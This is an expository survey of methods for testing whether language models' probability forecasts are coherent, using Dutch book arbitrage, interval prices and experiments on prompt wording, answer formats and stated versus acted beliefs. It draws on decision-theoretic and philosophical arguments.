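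Two prompts about the same event can also supply different information. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models estimate a probability before and after reading one new sentence, which the prompt introduced as something either "you learned" or "someone said". The 15 configurations tested included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 13 of them, the estimates moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less in the expected direction when the sentence was hearsay. Hearsay is weaker evidence, so a smaller change is reasonable, and an evaluator should not require the two prompts to produce the same probability.

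Small changes to the question can matter too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) varies the opening words between "Is it true that" and "Does it follow that". The two can be equivalent in a logic exercise but not in a forecast, because rain tomorrow may be 70 percent likely without following from anything in the prompt.

### Descriptions that list the possibilities

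"Death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" describe the same event, because "any other accident" covers whatever the list leaves out. Without that phrase, the second description would cover only some accidental deaths.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. On their account, an event seems more likely when its description is "unpacked" to spell out more of the possibilities it includes.

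Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea on 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list. "None of the above" on the short list is the same event as those three diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list combined. Doctors with the short list gave this event an average of 50 percent, while the probabilities for the four matching options on the long list added up to 69 percent.

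Each doctor saw only one list and knew that the answers should add up to 100 percent, so each doctor's own answers could have been coherent. An evaluator can give the same language model both lists in separate sessions and compare the two sets of quotes.

In a second experiment, 52 physicians each judged the probability of one of four outcomes for a patient with a heart attack, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Their average probabilities were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which total 164 percent. A bettor who sold all four tickets at these prices would keep 0.64, or 0.16 per unit staked. This loss does not depend on treating two descriptions as the same event, because the four tickets are on different events. When medical students instead judged either survival or death in hospital, the two averages totaled 99 percent.

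The original noise model of Costello and Watts produces the same pattern. With a misreading rate of *d*, the average answers for four exclusive and exhaustive events add up to 1 + 2*d*, but those for two such events add up to 1. A total of 164 percent requires *d* to be 0.32. No average answer could then be below 32 percent, but one of the physicians' averages was 14 percent. Noise remains a possible explanation, however, because each average came from only about 13 people. At the lower end of the confidence interval for the total, 134 percent, *d* would be 0.17, and the lowest possible average would be 17 percent, which is close to 14 percent.

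Physicians might also have taken the question as a hint that the outcome it named was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that such a hint should have raised the students' estimates of both survival and death, but this did not happen. The physicians in the second experiment also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. An evaluator testing a language model can address the objection more directly by choosing at random which possibilities to spell out and saying so in the prompt.

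### What "if A, then B" means

Everyday conditionals are hard to enter in M because they have more than one reading. On the *material* reading, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Asher and Bhar use this reading, which makes the conditional an ordinary event.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0 to "the company will go bankrupt this week" and also to "if the company goes bankrupt this week, its shares will rise". On the material reading, at least one of these statements must be true, because a conditional whose first part is false counts as true. A bettor can buy both tickets for nothing and collect at least 1, a guaranteed profit of 0.5 per unit staked.

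Many people would still answer no to both, because they would take the second question to be about what happens to the shares in a bankruptcy. On that reading, the bet is called off if there is no bankruptcy, so the two answers are coherent.

Dragonevskiy included conditionals in tests of four small models and found median profits between 0.345 and 0.500. A model that denied both A and "if A, then B" would produce a profit of 0.500. He had expected the ambiguity and kept these results out of his main measure. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by asking whether "A happens and B does not", or by asking explicitly for the probability of B given A.

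### Information and irrelevant notes

Andrews and Sarkar added text to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt but kept their 14 questions about a share's next-day return the same. They computed the profit separately for each version of the prompt, so their experiment does not test the law of one price. If the added text changed all 14 quotes but left them consistent with one another, the profit within that version would still be zero.

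Four versions supplied information or advice. Listing how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range lowered the mean profit. Telling the model to count those returns, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply judgement raised it greatly. Naming the company raised it a little, and giving both the name and a news headline raised it much more.

The first two may differ because the instructions make the model repeat the count in every session, and it can make a different mistake each time. A miscount of one day in 60 changes a proportion by 0.017. If the model makes that mistake for an event but not for its complement, the bettor earns about 0.008 per unit staked, four times the mean profit with the original prompt. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation.

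A headline is real information, so a forecaster may well change its probabilities after reading one. But all 14 questions came with the same headline, so the new probabilities should still be consistent with each other. The higher profit therefore shows that useful information can make a model's forecasts less consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar also added one of seven personal notes from the person requesting the forecast. The largest increases in profit, up to about tenfold, came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a remark that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent. They also list significant increases for notes about having had coffee, a phone battery at 70 percent, fear about the stock, and savings invested in the company, but not for a note about enjoying gambling.

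A small pull towards the number in the note could explain the effect of the gut feeling. The same sentence accompanied every question, so it suggested 70 percent for each of the four return ranges, which cannot all be that likely. If the model's quotes would otherwise be coherent and each moves 5 percent of the way towards 0.7, the four quotes add up to 1.09. A bettor who sells the model all four tickets then earns 0.0225 per unit staked, about ten times the original profit.

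Such a pull can be rational. The gut feeling is about a fall in the share price in one session and a rise in another, so the sessions contain different information. A forecaster who gave the person's opinion a little weight would raise both quotes. The optimistic note has a similar problem, because "this" could refer to the company or to the event in the question. The notes about coffee and the phone battery give better evidence of a fault, because they contain no information about any of the events.

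*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) found a weaker response to irrelevant text. The study showed six models two points on an unknown curve and asked for values elsewhere, one location per query. A warning that many curves could fit the points changed the spread of the answers substantially, while an unrelated warning about describing food changed it little. The two findings are compatible because Lei and Cooper measured how far whole distributions of predictions moved. Shifts of a percentage point or two could look small on that scale and still make a profit that starts at 0.002 several times larger.

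Lei and Cooper define a model's "belief" as its observable predictions under a particular prompt and way of asking. By this definition, two prompts that produce different predictions reveal two beliefs, which don't have to match. As with question order, an evaluator can call the difference incoherent only by assuming that the change in prompt should not matter. That assumption is reasonable for the food warning, but it would be wrong for another of their prompts, which named a false type of curve, because a model that trusts the prompt should change its predictions.

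### One claim in two formats

Dragonevskiy tested the law of one price across question formats. He used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. The claims concerned invented objects, capital cities and comparisons of real things such as mountains. He asked about each claim in Russian with yes or no as the answer, in English with true or false, and in Russian with numbered options. The price was the probability the model gave to an affirmative answer as the first token of its reply.

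| Model | Median profit within one format | Mean profit between two formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The profit between formats is half the gap between the two probabilities a model gives for the same claim, so the smallest model's probabilities differed by about 30 percentage points on average and the 7B model's by about 13. A profit above 0.25 means a gap of more than 50 points, so the model gave the claim a probability above 50% in one format and below 50% in the other.

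The first column was the main measure, and all four medians are below 0.05, the threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for a negligible value. This triggered his written stopping rule, which was to close the research programme. He accepts that outcome for the measure he had chosen and calls everything he found afterwards a post-hoc diagnosis. He recorded the rule in a dated file in his own project folder but did not deposit it with an outside registry.

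Dragonevskiy planned from the start to compare formats, but he made those comparisons the main finding only after seeing the results. He also dropped the numbered format and reported a mean instead of his original measure, a median. A few large gaps can raise a mean, so the two profit columns are not directly comparable. The result needs to be tested in a new experiment with those choices fixed in advance.

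The cause of the gap is also uncertain, because the two remaining formats differ in language as well as in answer words. In the Russian format, the smallest model's median profit on a claim and its negation was 0.472, close to the maximum of 0.5, so it typically gave nearly the same extreme answer to both. Some of its large gap between formats may come from a tendency to give the same yes or no answer in Russian regardless of the claim.

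Random sampling of answers does not contribute to these gaps, because Dragonevskiy used the token probabilities directly. Rewording noise may contribute, and correcting for it with Potash's method would require several wordings in each format.

### Why a perfect text predictor can have two prices

Dragonevskiy also proves that training a model to predict text can itself produce different probabilities for the same claim. For example, two authors might each have written half of a collection of texts. The first always asserts that one mountain is higher than another, and writes formally 70 percent of the time. The second always denies it, and writes formally 30 percent of the time.

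Given a formal text, a perfect predictor assigns probability 0.7 to the first author having written it, and therefore 0.7 to the claim. Given an informal text, it assigns the same claim 0.3. Both are correct predictions of the text. In each style, the probabilities of the claim and its denial sum to 1, so a bettor who uses only one style cannot guarantee a profit. But a bettor who sells the predictor a ticket on the claim in the formal style and buys one in the informal style makes a guaranteed profit of 0.4, or 0.2 per unit staked.

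In general, if the first author uses the formal style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the second with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the two prices differ by ρ. A bettor who buys one ticket at the lower price and sells one at the higher price is certain to gain ρ, or ρ/2 per unit staked. More text or a larger model does not reduce this gap, because the predictor already matches the texts perfectly. The usual training objective scores each prediction in its own context and does not compare the prices of one claim across contexts. Dragonevskiy argues that only an added training term that makes this comparison can close the gap, and in his own experiments such a term narrowed it.

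One objection is that the predictor is behaving rationally, because style is evidence about the author and a reasoner should use all its evidence. Dragonevskiy agrees that this is true of the texts, but replies that a person who questions a deployed model chooses the style or language freely, and that this choice is not evidence about the height of a mountain. The law of one price applies only to formats that the deployer has declared equivalent in meaning, and he describes the problem as a mismatch between imitating text and assisting users, not as an error in Bayesian reasoning.

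The reply is convincing when the evaluator chooses the wording, as Dragonevskiy did by asking about every claim in every format. It is weaker when real users choose the wording, because someone who uses insider terms to ask about a company may know something about it.

The objection also shows how easily two events can be mistaken for one. The predictor's 0.7 is the probability that the writer of a formal text will assert the claim, and its 0.3 is the probability that the writer of an informal text will. These numbers are coherent as prices for those two events. They produce a sure loss only when someone uses both as prices for the claim itself, as people do when they ask the model for facts.

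The theorem describes an idealised predictor and a very simple collection of texts, while Dragonevskiy's four models had further training after learning to predict text. He acknowledges that finding a pattern that fits the theorem does not test it. The theorem also does not explain why the 3B Qwen model had a smaller gap than the 7B one.

### Faults in reading the answers

Turning token probabilities into a price can introduce errors of its own. Dragonevskiy found three such faults:

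- The letter for one answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the answers, and he discarded the first run.
- The template for a model's reasoning mode used up the position where he expected the first token of the answer.
- Prices from the format with numbered options had correlations of only about 0.02 to 0.4 with prices from the other two formats, and the answers flipped when he added an irrelevant introduction.

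He excluded a group of questions if less than half of the probability fell on tokens he recognised as answers. None of these faults reliably triggered this filter. In the first case, nearly all the probability was on recognised tokens, but his program gave them the wrong meaning. He noticed the faults because they created large profits between formats.

A large gap between formats is hard to interpret, because it can mean that the model is incoherent or that the evaluator has misread its answers. Removing the format that disagrees most lowers the measured profit in either case, so the evaluator needs checks that do not depend on the gap.

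One check is to list the first token of every possible answer and confirm that no two answers share one. Another is to include claims the model certainly knows, such as "Paris is the capital of France", in every format. If the model gives that claim a probability near zero in one format, the answers in that format are probably reversed. Swapping the labels of the options shows whether the model is choosing an option by its label or by its content.

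Asking about each claim and its negation can reveal a general preference for "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* separates this bias from sensitivity to whether the question is positive or negative. For example, if a model gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.7 to its negation, the average is 0.3 above the correct value of 0.5, and only the 0.2 gap between the two answers depends on which one is asked about.

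Finally, the evaluator can sample many complete answers from the model and compare their frequencies with the probability of the first token. Dragonevskiy recommends that future work average over sampled answers. A collision between tokens would then appear as a difference between the recorded price and the answers the model writes.

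## Interval prices as an allowance for noise

A single fair price leaves no room for error, but Walley's theory also lets an agent set its buying price below its selling price. An evaluator can use this gap to allow for noise by lowering each of a model's quotes slightly to get a buying price and raising it slightly to get a selling price.

### The smallest spread that prevents a sure loss

Suppose the evaluator widens every quote *p* to the interval [*p* − δ, *p* + δ]. The model then buys a ticket for *p* − δ and sells it for *p* + δ. These prices avoid sure loss exactly when δ is at least the arbitrage profit against the original quotes.

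Prices avoid sure loss exactly when some probability distribution gives every event a probability inside its interval. Here, each of those probabilities must be within δ of the quote for that event. The smallest δ that makes this possible is the distance from the quotes to the nearest coherent list, which equals the arbitrage profit by the duality proof given earlier.

The spread acts as a fee on the bettor, who pays δ more for each unit he buys and receives δ less for each unit he sells. A total stake of 1 therefore costs him an extra δ in every outcome. If he could guarantee a profit of 0.05 with that stake at the original quotes, a δ of 0.03 would reduce the profit to 0.02, and a δ of 0.05 would reduce it to zero.

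The arbitrage profit is therefore the smallest uniform spread between buying and selling prices at which the quotes avoid a sure loss. For next-day returns, this spread averages about 0.4 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 40 for Mistral Small 3.2.

If some quotes are noisier than others, the evaluator can widen each one by *k* times its standard deviation *s*ᵢ. The linear program finds the smallest *k* that removes the guaranteed loss if the limit on the bettor's stakes becomes Σ *s*ᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1. This *k* measures the violation in standard deviations.

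### Three quotes for one event

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.66 for the same event in three sessions. The model's commitments depend on how people use these answers.

| Use of the three quotes | Buys at | Sells at | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a bet only if every quote supports it | 0.55 | 0.66 | none |
| Act on the average | 0.61 | 0.61 | none |
| Honour every quote | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

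The cautious agent in the first row avoids a guaranteed loss on this event, because any probability from 0.55 to 0.66 fits its prices. The system in the last row loses for certain, because a bettor can sell it a ticket for 0.66, buy an identical one from it for 0.55, and keep 0.11 whether or not the event happens. A fourth quote of 0.50 would raise both the gap between the cautious agent's prices and the other system's loss from 0.11 to 0.16.

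An insurer whose chatbot gives binding prices to customers in separate sessions must honour every quote. An investment firm that asks a model several times, and trades only if all the answers favour the trade, is a cautious agent. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) follows the middle row, asking a model for each forecast three times and using the mean. Ordinary users who each ask once are most like the insurer's customers, since each acts on a single number, although usually nobody takes both sides.

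The cautious agent can still lose when it also bets on a second event. Suppose the model's quotes for the event not happening are 0.46, 0.49 and 0.52. The agent will then buy a ticket on the event for 0.55 and a ticket against it for 0.46, paying 1.01 for a certain return of 1.

But the cautious reading is lenient. If the averages of the repeated quotes are coherent, the intervals always pass, because each average lies between the lowest and highest quote. The intervals can also pass when the averages are incoherent, and this becomes more likely as the evaluator collects more answers, since new answers can widen the intervals but not narrow them.

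### Choosing the spread in advance

Any list of quotes passes with a large enough δ, so an evaluator who chooses δ after seeing the violation learns nothing from the pass. The resulting intervals can also be wider than the range of probabilities they jointly allow. If a model quotes 0.62 for A and 0.46 for "not A", the arbitrage profit is 0.04. With δ = 0.04, the interval for A is [0.58, 0.66], but the interval for "not A" is [0.42, 0.50], which requires A to have a probability between 0.50 and 0.58, so only 0.58 satisfies both.

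The evaluator should instead measure how much repeated answers vary and set δ before running the test. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) gives an idea of how large this noise can be. Its forecasting system ran five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the final probabilities had an average standard deviation of 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini. These figures include variation in the system's research and reasoning as well as in the final number.

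Suppose each quote has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.041. For one event and its complement, widening each quote by δ = 0.057 on either side lets a coherent model pass 95 percent of the time. For the 14 questions about a share, δ must be at least 0.078, because the bettor can search more combinations of bets. With these values of δ, the interval test is equivalent to the hypothesis test described earlier, since the widened quotes fail exactly when the profit exceeds that test's threshold.

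A high correlation between repeated forecasts is not enough to set δ. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, about 96 percent of the variance in the model's forecasts came from differences between the survey responses it was forecasting rather than from repetition. If the same share held for a set of probabilities with a total standard deviation of 0.25, the noise would still have a standard deviation of 0.05.

The evaluator also has to decide which kinds of noise to allow for. GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly varied across Andrews and Sarkar's five passes, so an allowance for sampling noise alone would be very small. An allowance for rewording noise could be much larger, but it would also permit some differences between wordings that violate the law of one price.

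Basing δ on each model's own noise also gives noisier models a more lenient test. A developer could help a model pass by raising its temperature. To compare models, an evaluator should use the same δ for all of them and report how noisy each one is.

This allowance for noise also differs from the gap between lower and upper prices in Walley's theory, which can express thin or conflicting evidence. A model that knows almost nothing about an event can still give the same probability every time. If an evaluator widens an answer of 0.62 to [0.58, 0.66], the user who received that answer has still seen only 0.62.

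### What a wide spread hides

Suppose the model above quotes 0.62 and 0.46 on average, each quote has a random error of standard deviation 0.03, and the evaluator asks each question once. The table compares the chance of catching this model with the chance of wrongly failing an equally noisy coherent model.

| δ | Average interval for A | Incoherent model fails | Coherent model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
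| 0.02 | [0.60, 0.64] | 83% | 35% |
| 0.042 | [0.578, 0.662] | 46% | 5% |
| 0.06 | [0.56, 0.68] | 17% | 0.5% |
| 0.10 | [0.52, 0.72] | 0.2% | almost never |
| 1 | [0, 1] | never | never |

At a δ of 0.042, the test misses the incoherent model more than half the time. In the last row, the intervals, cut off at 0 and 1, commit the model only to buying a ticket for nothing and selling it for 1. A bettor cannot learn from those prices what the model thinks of A, and cannot gain from them either, so an agent that answers [0, 1] to every question always passes.

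Averaging repeated answers handles the noise better. With ten answers to each question, the evaluator can use the threshold of 0.013 calculated earlier and will catch this model almost every time. If the evaluator instead used the lowest and highest of the ten answers as prices, the model's buying prices for the two tickets would add up to about 0.99 on average, so the model would usually pass.

### Asking the model for two prices

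An evaluator can also get the spread from the model, by asking for the highest price at which it would buy a ticket and the lowest at which it would sell one. The linear program changes only in that the bettor pays the model's selling price for each ticket he buys and receives its buying price for each ticket he sells.

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) tried two related prompts in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. One asks for the most the model would pay, for each candidate answer, for a bet that pays one dollar if that answer is correct, and requires these prices to add up to one dollar. A cautious buyer would often offer less than a dollar in total, so this rule turns the buying prices into something like fair prices. The other prompt asks for an interval for each answer, from the lowest probability the model finds plausible to the highest it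 could defend.

After the interval prompt, their program checks that the lower probabilities add up to at most 1 and prompts the model again if they do not. A higher total would create a sure loss, so the program removes such cases before anyone can count them. That is sensible for producing usable intervals, but an evaluator who wants to know how often a model's answers create a sure loss should keep the first reply.

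The program also leaves out half of the check, because the score that Yang and colleagues compute from a whole list uses only the lower probabilities. That score would miss upper probabilities that are too low, such as the 0.4 and 0.5 in the earlier example of stated ranges. For a complete list of exclusive answers, the intervals avoid sure loss exactly when every lower end is at most its upper end, the lower ends add up to at most 1, and the upper ends add up to at least 1.

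A model asked for its buying and selling prices in one prompt can easily put them in the right order, but it may not do so when asked in separate prompts. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. The small open models they tested showed the reverse, setting selling prices below buying prices. Such a model could buy an object for 6 dollars and sell it back for 5. The experiment used consumer goods, so it doesn't establish that models make the same mistake with bets, but an evaluator should check for it before running the full program.

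Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, get intervals without asking the model for them. They train five adapters, small sets of extra weights added to one language model, on the same data with different settings. Each adapter produces token probabilities for the possible answers, and the lowest and highest of the five probabilities for each answer form its interval. This applies the cautious use of repeated quotes to adapters instead of sessions.

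For a given question, these intervals cannot incur a sure loss, because each adapter's probabilities form a distribution that lies within all of them. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that the adapters are any good. As with repeated quotes, adding an adapter can widen the intervals but never narrow them, and an error in the underlying model can remain in all five adapters.

### Whether the intervals carry information

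Manchingal and colleagues tested their method on models with seven to nine billion parameters. They sorted the answers to multiple-choice questions into 30 groups by confidence, and in 24 of them the share of correct answers fell within the interval. Most of the misses were among the most confident answers. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. When the researchers replaced the supporting text with the wrong text, the system committed on 65–71 percent of questions, down from 87–92 percent.

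The intervals that models state in words are also somewhat informative. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini infer a word-scrambling rule from up to 80 examples. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its intervals became narrower. Random changes to the capital letters in the examples hardly affected the width, so the width seemed to reflect missing knowledge more than randomness in the task.

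The benefit was less consistent on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues measured how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the intervals scored 0.79 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a single stated confidence scored 0.73. With GPT-5, both scored 0.86. These scores varied little over five repetitions, but stable scores don't show that a model gives the same two prices when asked again. If it buys at 0.55 in one session and sells at 0.50 in another, a deployment that must honour both prices still loses 0.05.

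Other research asks models for intervals around unknown quantities and finds that the intervals are much too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models for 95 percent intervals around population statistics such as the prevalence of health conditions. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues found that 99 percent intervals for rough numerical estimates contained the true value 65 percent of the time.

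A 95 percent interval for a disease rate amounts to a single fair price of 0.95 for a ticket that pays 1 if the rate lies inside the interval, not to a pair of prices. That price can be badly inaccurate without creating a sure loss. The results still suggest that an evaluator shouldn't accept a model's own account of its uncertainty without checking it.

The relative width of such intervals is still informative. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that wider intervals generally go with larger errors, and *QuantSightBench* (2026) finds the same tendency, though it is much stronger in some models than in others. But the prompt can change the width without making the intervals more reliable. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), adding the fullest background information made 80 percent intervals about 21 percent wider on average, with no clear change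 in how often they contained the result. Across the prompts, the intervals contained the result only 46 to 54 percent of the time.

A wide interval protects a model from the bettor, so the model would need an incentive to report intervals that reflect its actual uncertainty. Ordinary scoring rules provide this incentive for single probabilities, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) starts from results showing that no fixed scoring rule can do the same for imprecise forecasts, and proposes a randomised one. Dragonevskiy suggests training a model with accuracy scores that reward narrow intervals and against bettors who profit when the intervals are narrower than the evidence justifies. He conjectures that the width would settle at the model's actual uncertainty, but his experiments so far have used only single prices.

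## What a detected sure loss shows about the model

When the linear program finds a sure loss, the evaluator knows that a list of numbers is incoherent. It is tempting to add that the model has incoherent beliefs. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in a survey also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out this reasoning for people: their degrees of belief match their betting prices, incoherent prices allow a Dutch book, and anyone open to a Dutch book is irrational. For a language model, the argument needs five premises:

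1. The quotes are prices at which the model would act.
2. A bettor may combine the bets, at any stake.
3. The events are related in the way the evaluator assumed.
4. One agent made all the quotes.
5. The loss is larger than noise and distortion could produce.

If all five hold, the model's beliefs are incoherent.

### Stated probabilities and choices

The probability a language model states when asked may have no connection with anything else the model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a connection in four medical diagnosis tasks. Two used real patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used a paediatrics expert's probability models of fever and crying in children.

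Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, five times each. In one session, each model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They made no assumption about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

The researchers first checked whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about a patient's condition. If it does, then among patients given a probability of 0.3, those the model diagnoses with the condition should have it no more often than the rest. If 40 percent of the diagnosed patients have it and only 25 percent of the rest do, the model's diagnoses reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out.

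All 16 combinations of model and task failed this check, but the failures varied in size. Yamin and colleagues predicted the model's choices from its stated probabilities, then added the patient's true condition, which the model had not seen. Adding it reduced the prediction error by between 0.2 and 11.5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning, depending on the task, and by 23 percent for DeepSeek R1 on the fever task. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the true condition still improved the predictions after the researchers had added the patient's details.

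Random variation could explain part of this, since repeated answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If noise makes the model state 0.3 when its underlying probability is 0.4, and its choice follows the 0.4, the choice will be more informative about the patient than the stated number.

The other main check was whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. For the choice between yes and no, 15 of the 16 combinations showed no significant violation. The exception was Llama 4 Scout on diabetes.

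These results connect a model's stated probabilities to its choices, but they do not show that it would bet at those probabilities. Suppose a model states 0.60 for A and 0.50 for "not A" but always acts as if the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45. It could still be more willing to bet on a claim when its stated probability is higher, but no bettor could guarantee a profit against it, because the probabilities it acts on add up to 1.

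Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closer to testing prices. They gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. Several of the decision prompts were equivalent: act if the probability exceeds one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm when deciding whether to act, or decide whether to take a bet at two-to-one odds.

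For each case, Smolin and Wilder used some of the model's answers to infer a single hidden number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly. The choice between a threshold, a cost and a bet affected these models much less than weaker ones. The first premise is therefore roughly true of strong models making a single decision about one event.

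This may be less true when a model has to anticipate an opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing simple games chose quite differently when the prompt included the model's own belief about its opponent than when it didn't.

Some probabilities are also the wrong betting prices for any agent. In an example that Hájek adapts from earlier work, a person thinks that if the CIA were spying on them, they would probably never know. They should still pay a high price for a bet that they will know, if the bet is void unless someone establishes that the spying took place, because by then they would know. Similarly, a model may give a high probability that an accounting fraud, if there is one, will stay hidden. That probability is the wrong price for a bet conditional on the fraud, because nobody can settle the bet until the fraud comes to light.

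An agent might also use more than one of its probabilities to price a ticket. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a share rising and 0.5 to it not rising. A ticket on the rise, bought for 0.6, gains 0.4 or loses 0.6. If the model weighs the gain by 0.6 and the loss by 0.5, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.06, so it refuses the ticket. Its fair prices for the two tickets are then 0.6/1.1 and 0.5/1.1, which sum to 1, so the bettor makes no profit by selling it both.

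The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with the underlying point that anyone who equates a degree of belief with a fair price has already assumed that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. But this defence works only for faults between an event and its complement. A model that quotes 0.3 for each of the four return ranges and 0.7 for each complement would still lose money.

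### Whether the bets add up

The second premise relies on what philosophers call the *package principle*, that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values. Hájek describes two ways it can fail.

One reason a sure loss may not show incoherent beliefs is that money is not always worth the same to a person. Suppose someone has 60 cents, needs a dollar for the bus home, and considers A and "not A" equally likely. They might pay all 60 cents for a one-dollar ticket on either one. The two prices sum to $1.20, although the person's degrees of belief are coherent.

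Placing one bet can also affect another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates him betting on politics. Either bet may look good alone, but betting on Labour makes him less likely to win the bet on her mood.

Stating the payoffs in units of utility would solve the bus fare problem. But Hájek notes that utility is usually defined through a theorem that derives both utilities and coherent probabilities from consistent preferences. Someone who accepts that theorem already has an argument for coherence and hardly needs a Dutch book. David Christensen instead considers "simple agents", who value only money and value each unit equally. He argues that incoherent beliefs are defective in such agents and therefore in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the defect may lie in the combination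 of the agent's beliefs and preferences, so the same beliefs might be harmless in an agent with different preferences.

How serious these objections are for a language model depends on the prompt. A request for a probability mentions no money, so the bus fare problem need not arise, but the evaluator has to show that the probability can be treated as a price. If the evaluator asks how much the model would pay, the answer is a price, but it may reflect an attitude to money as well as an opinion about the event.

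When the bets are offered in separate sessions, the model also never considers them together. This matters for judging the model, since it might have declined the second bet if it had known about the first. But a company that honours both bets still bears the combined loss, whatever the model would have preferred.

Another objection is that incoherent prices also permit sure gains. If a bettor buys tickets from the model at its quotes of 0.6 and 0.5, the model collects 1.1 and pays out 1, so it is certain to gain 0.1. Hájek calls the corresponding argument, that one ought to be incoherent, the "Czech Book Argument".

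The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his solution, which assumes that agents accept better-than-fair bets as well as fair ones. A coherent agent can then make sure gains too. If its prices are 0.6 and 0.4, it will sell the two tickets to anyone who offers 0.65 and 0.45. Only incoherent agents can be made to take a sure loss. A bettor who wants a profit will choose the direction in which the model loses.

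### The remaining premises

The evaluator can check the relations among the events without knowing anything about the model. Mistakes about these relations create false alarms, for example when the evaluator wrongly assumes that two questions about the temperature in New York refer to the same weather station.

The single-agent premise is secure if the evaluator is judging the model or the company that deploys it, but not if each conversation counts as a separate agent.

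Potash found a persistent residual in Gemini 3.8 Flash that noise between wordings could not explain, but not in GLM 5.3. Even a persistent loss can arise from coherent underlying probabilities if the model's answers shrink towards one half, because averaging the answers does not remove the shrinkage.

### From incoherent quotes to incoherent beliefs

A detected loss can support three conclusions, each stronger than the one before.

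| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This set of quotes is incoherent | The events are related as assumed |
| A system that trades on the quotes can be exploited | The system also honours the quotes and lets a bettor combine them |
| The model has incoherent beliefs | All five premises |

There is a good case for stopping at the first conclusion. Andrews and Sarkar define the guaranteed profit using only the quotes and the relations among the events, so later discoveries about the model cannot overturn the result. It holds for noisy quotes, and even for a list compiled from several models. It is also enough to show users that the forecasts need correcting, even though most of them never bet on forecasts.

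The second conclusion is about a system with money at stake, such as the insurer's chatbot that gives binding prices. The loss need not exceed noise, because random differences between binding quotes also cost money. But the bettor must be able to see the quotes and trade at them, and his profit must exceed his costs. Fees above 0.21 percent of the stakes would eliminate the average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked against GPT-OSS-120B. The profit of 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2 would cover much higher fees.

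Someone who stops here can argue that beliefs add nothing to the explanation. The system loses money because it turns text into trades without checking whether the trades together guarantee a loss. The company can prevent this by running the linear program before it commits to any price, whatever the model believes.

Philosophers reach the third conclusion by treating the lost money as a symptom of inconsistency. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the exact form in which the options were offered. Hájek quotes Brad Armendt, who calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency", meaning that someone gives the same thing two different evaluations at once and uses both to guide choices. In Goldstein's casino game, the model pays more for separate bets on A and B than it charges for a bet on "A or B", so it appears to fit this description.

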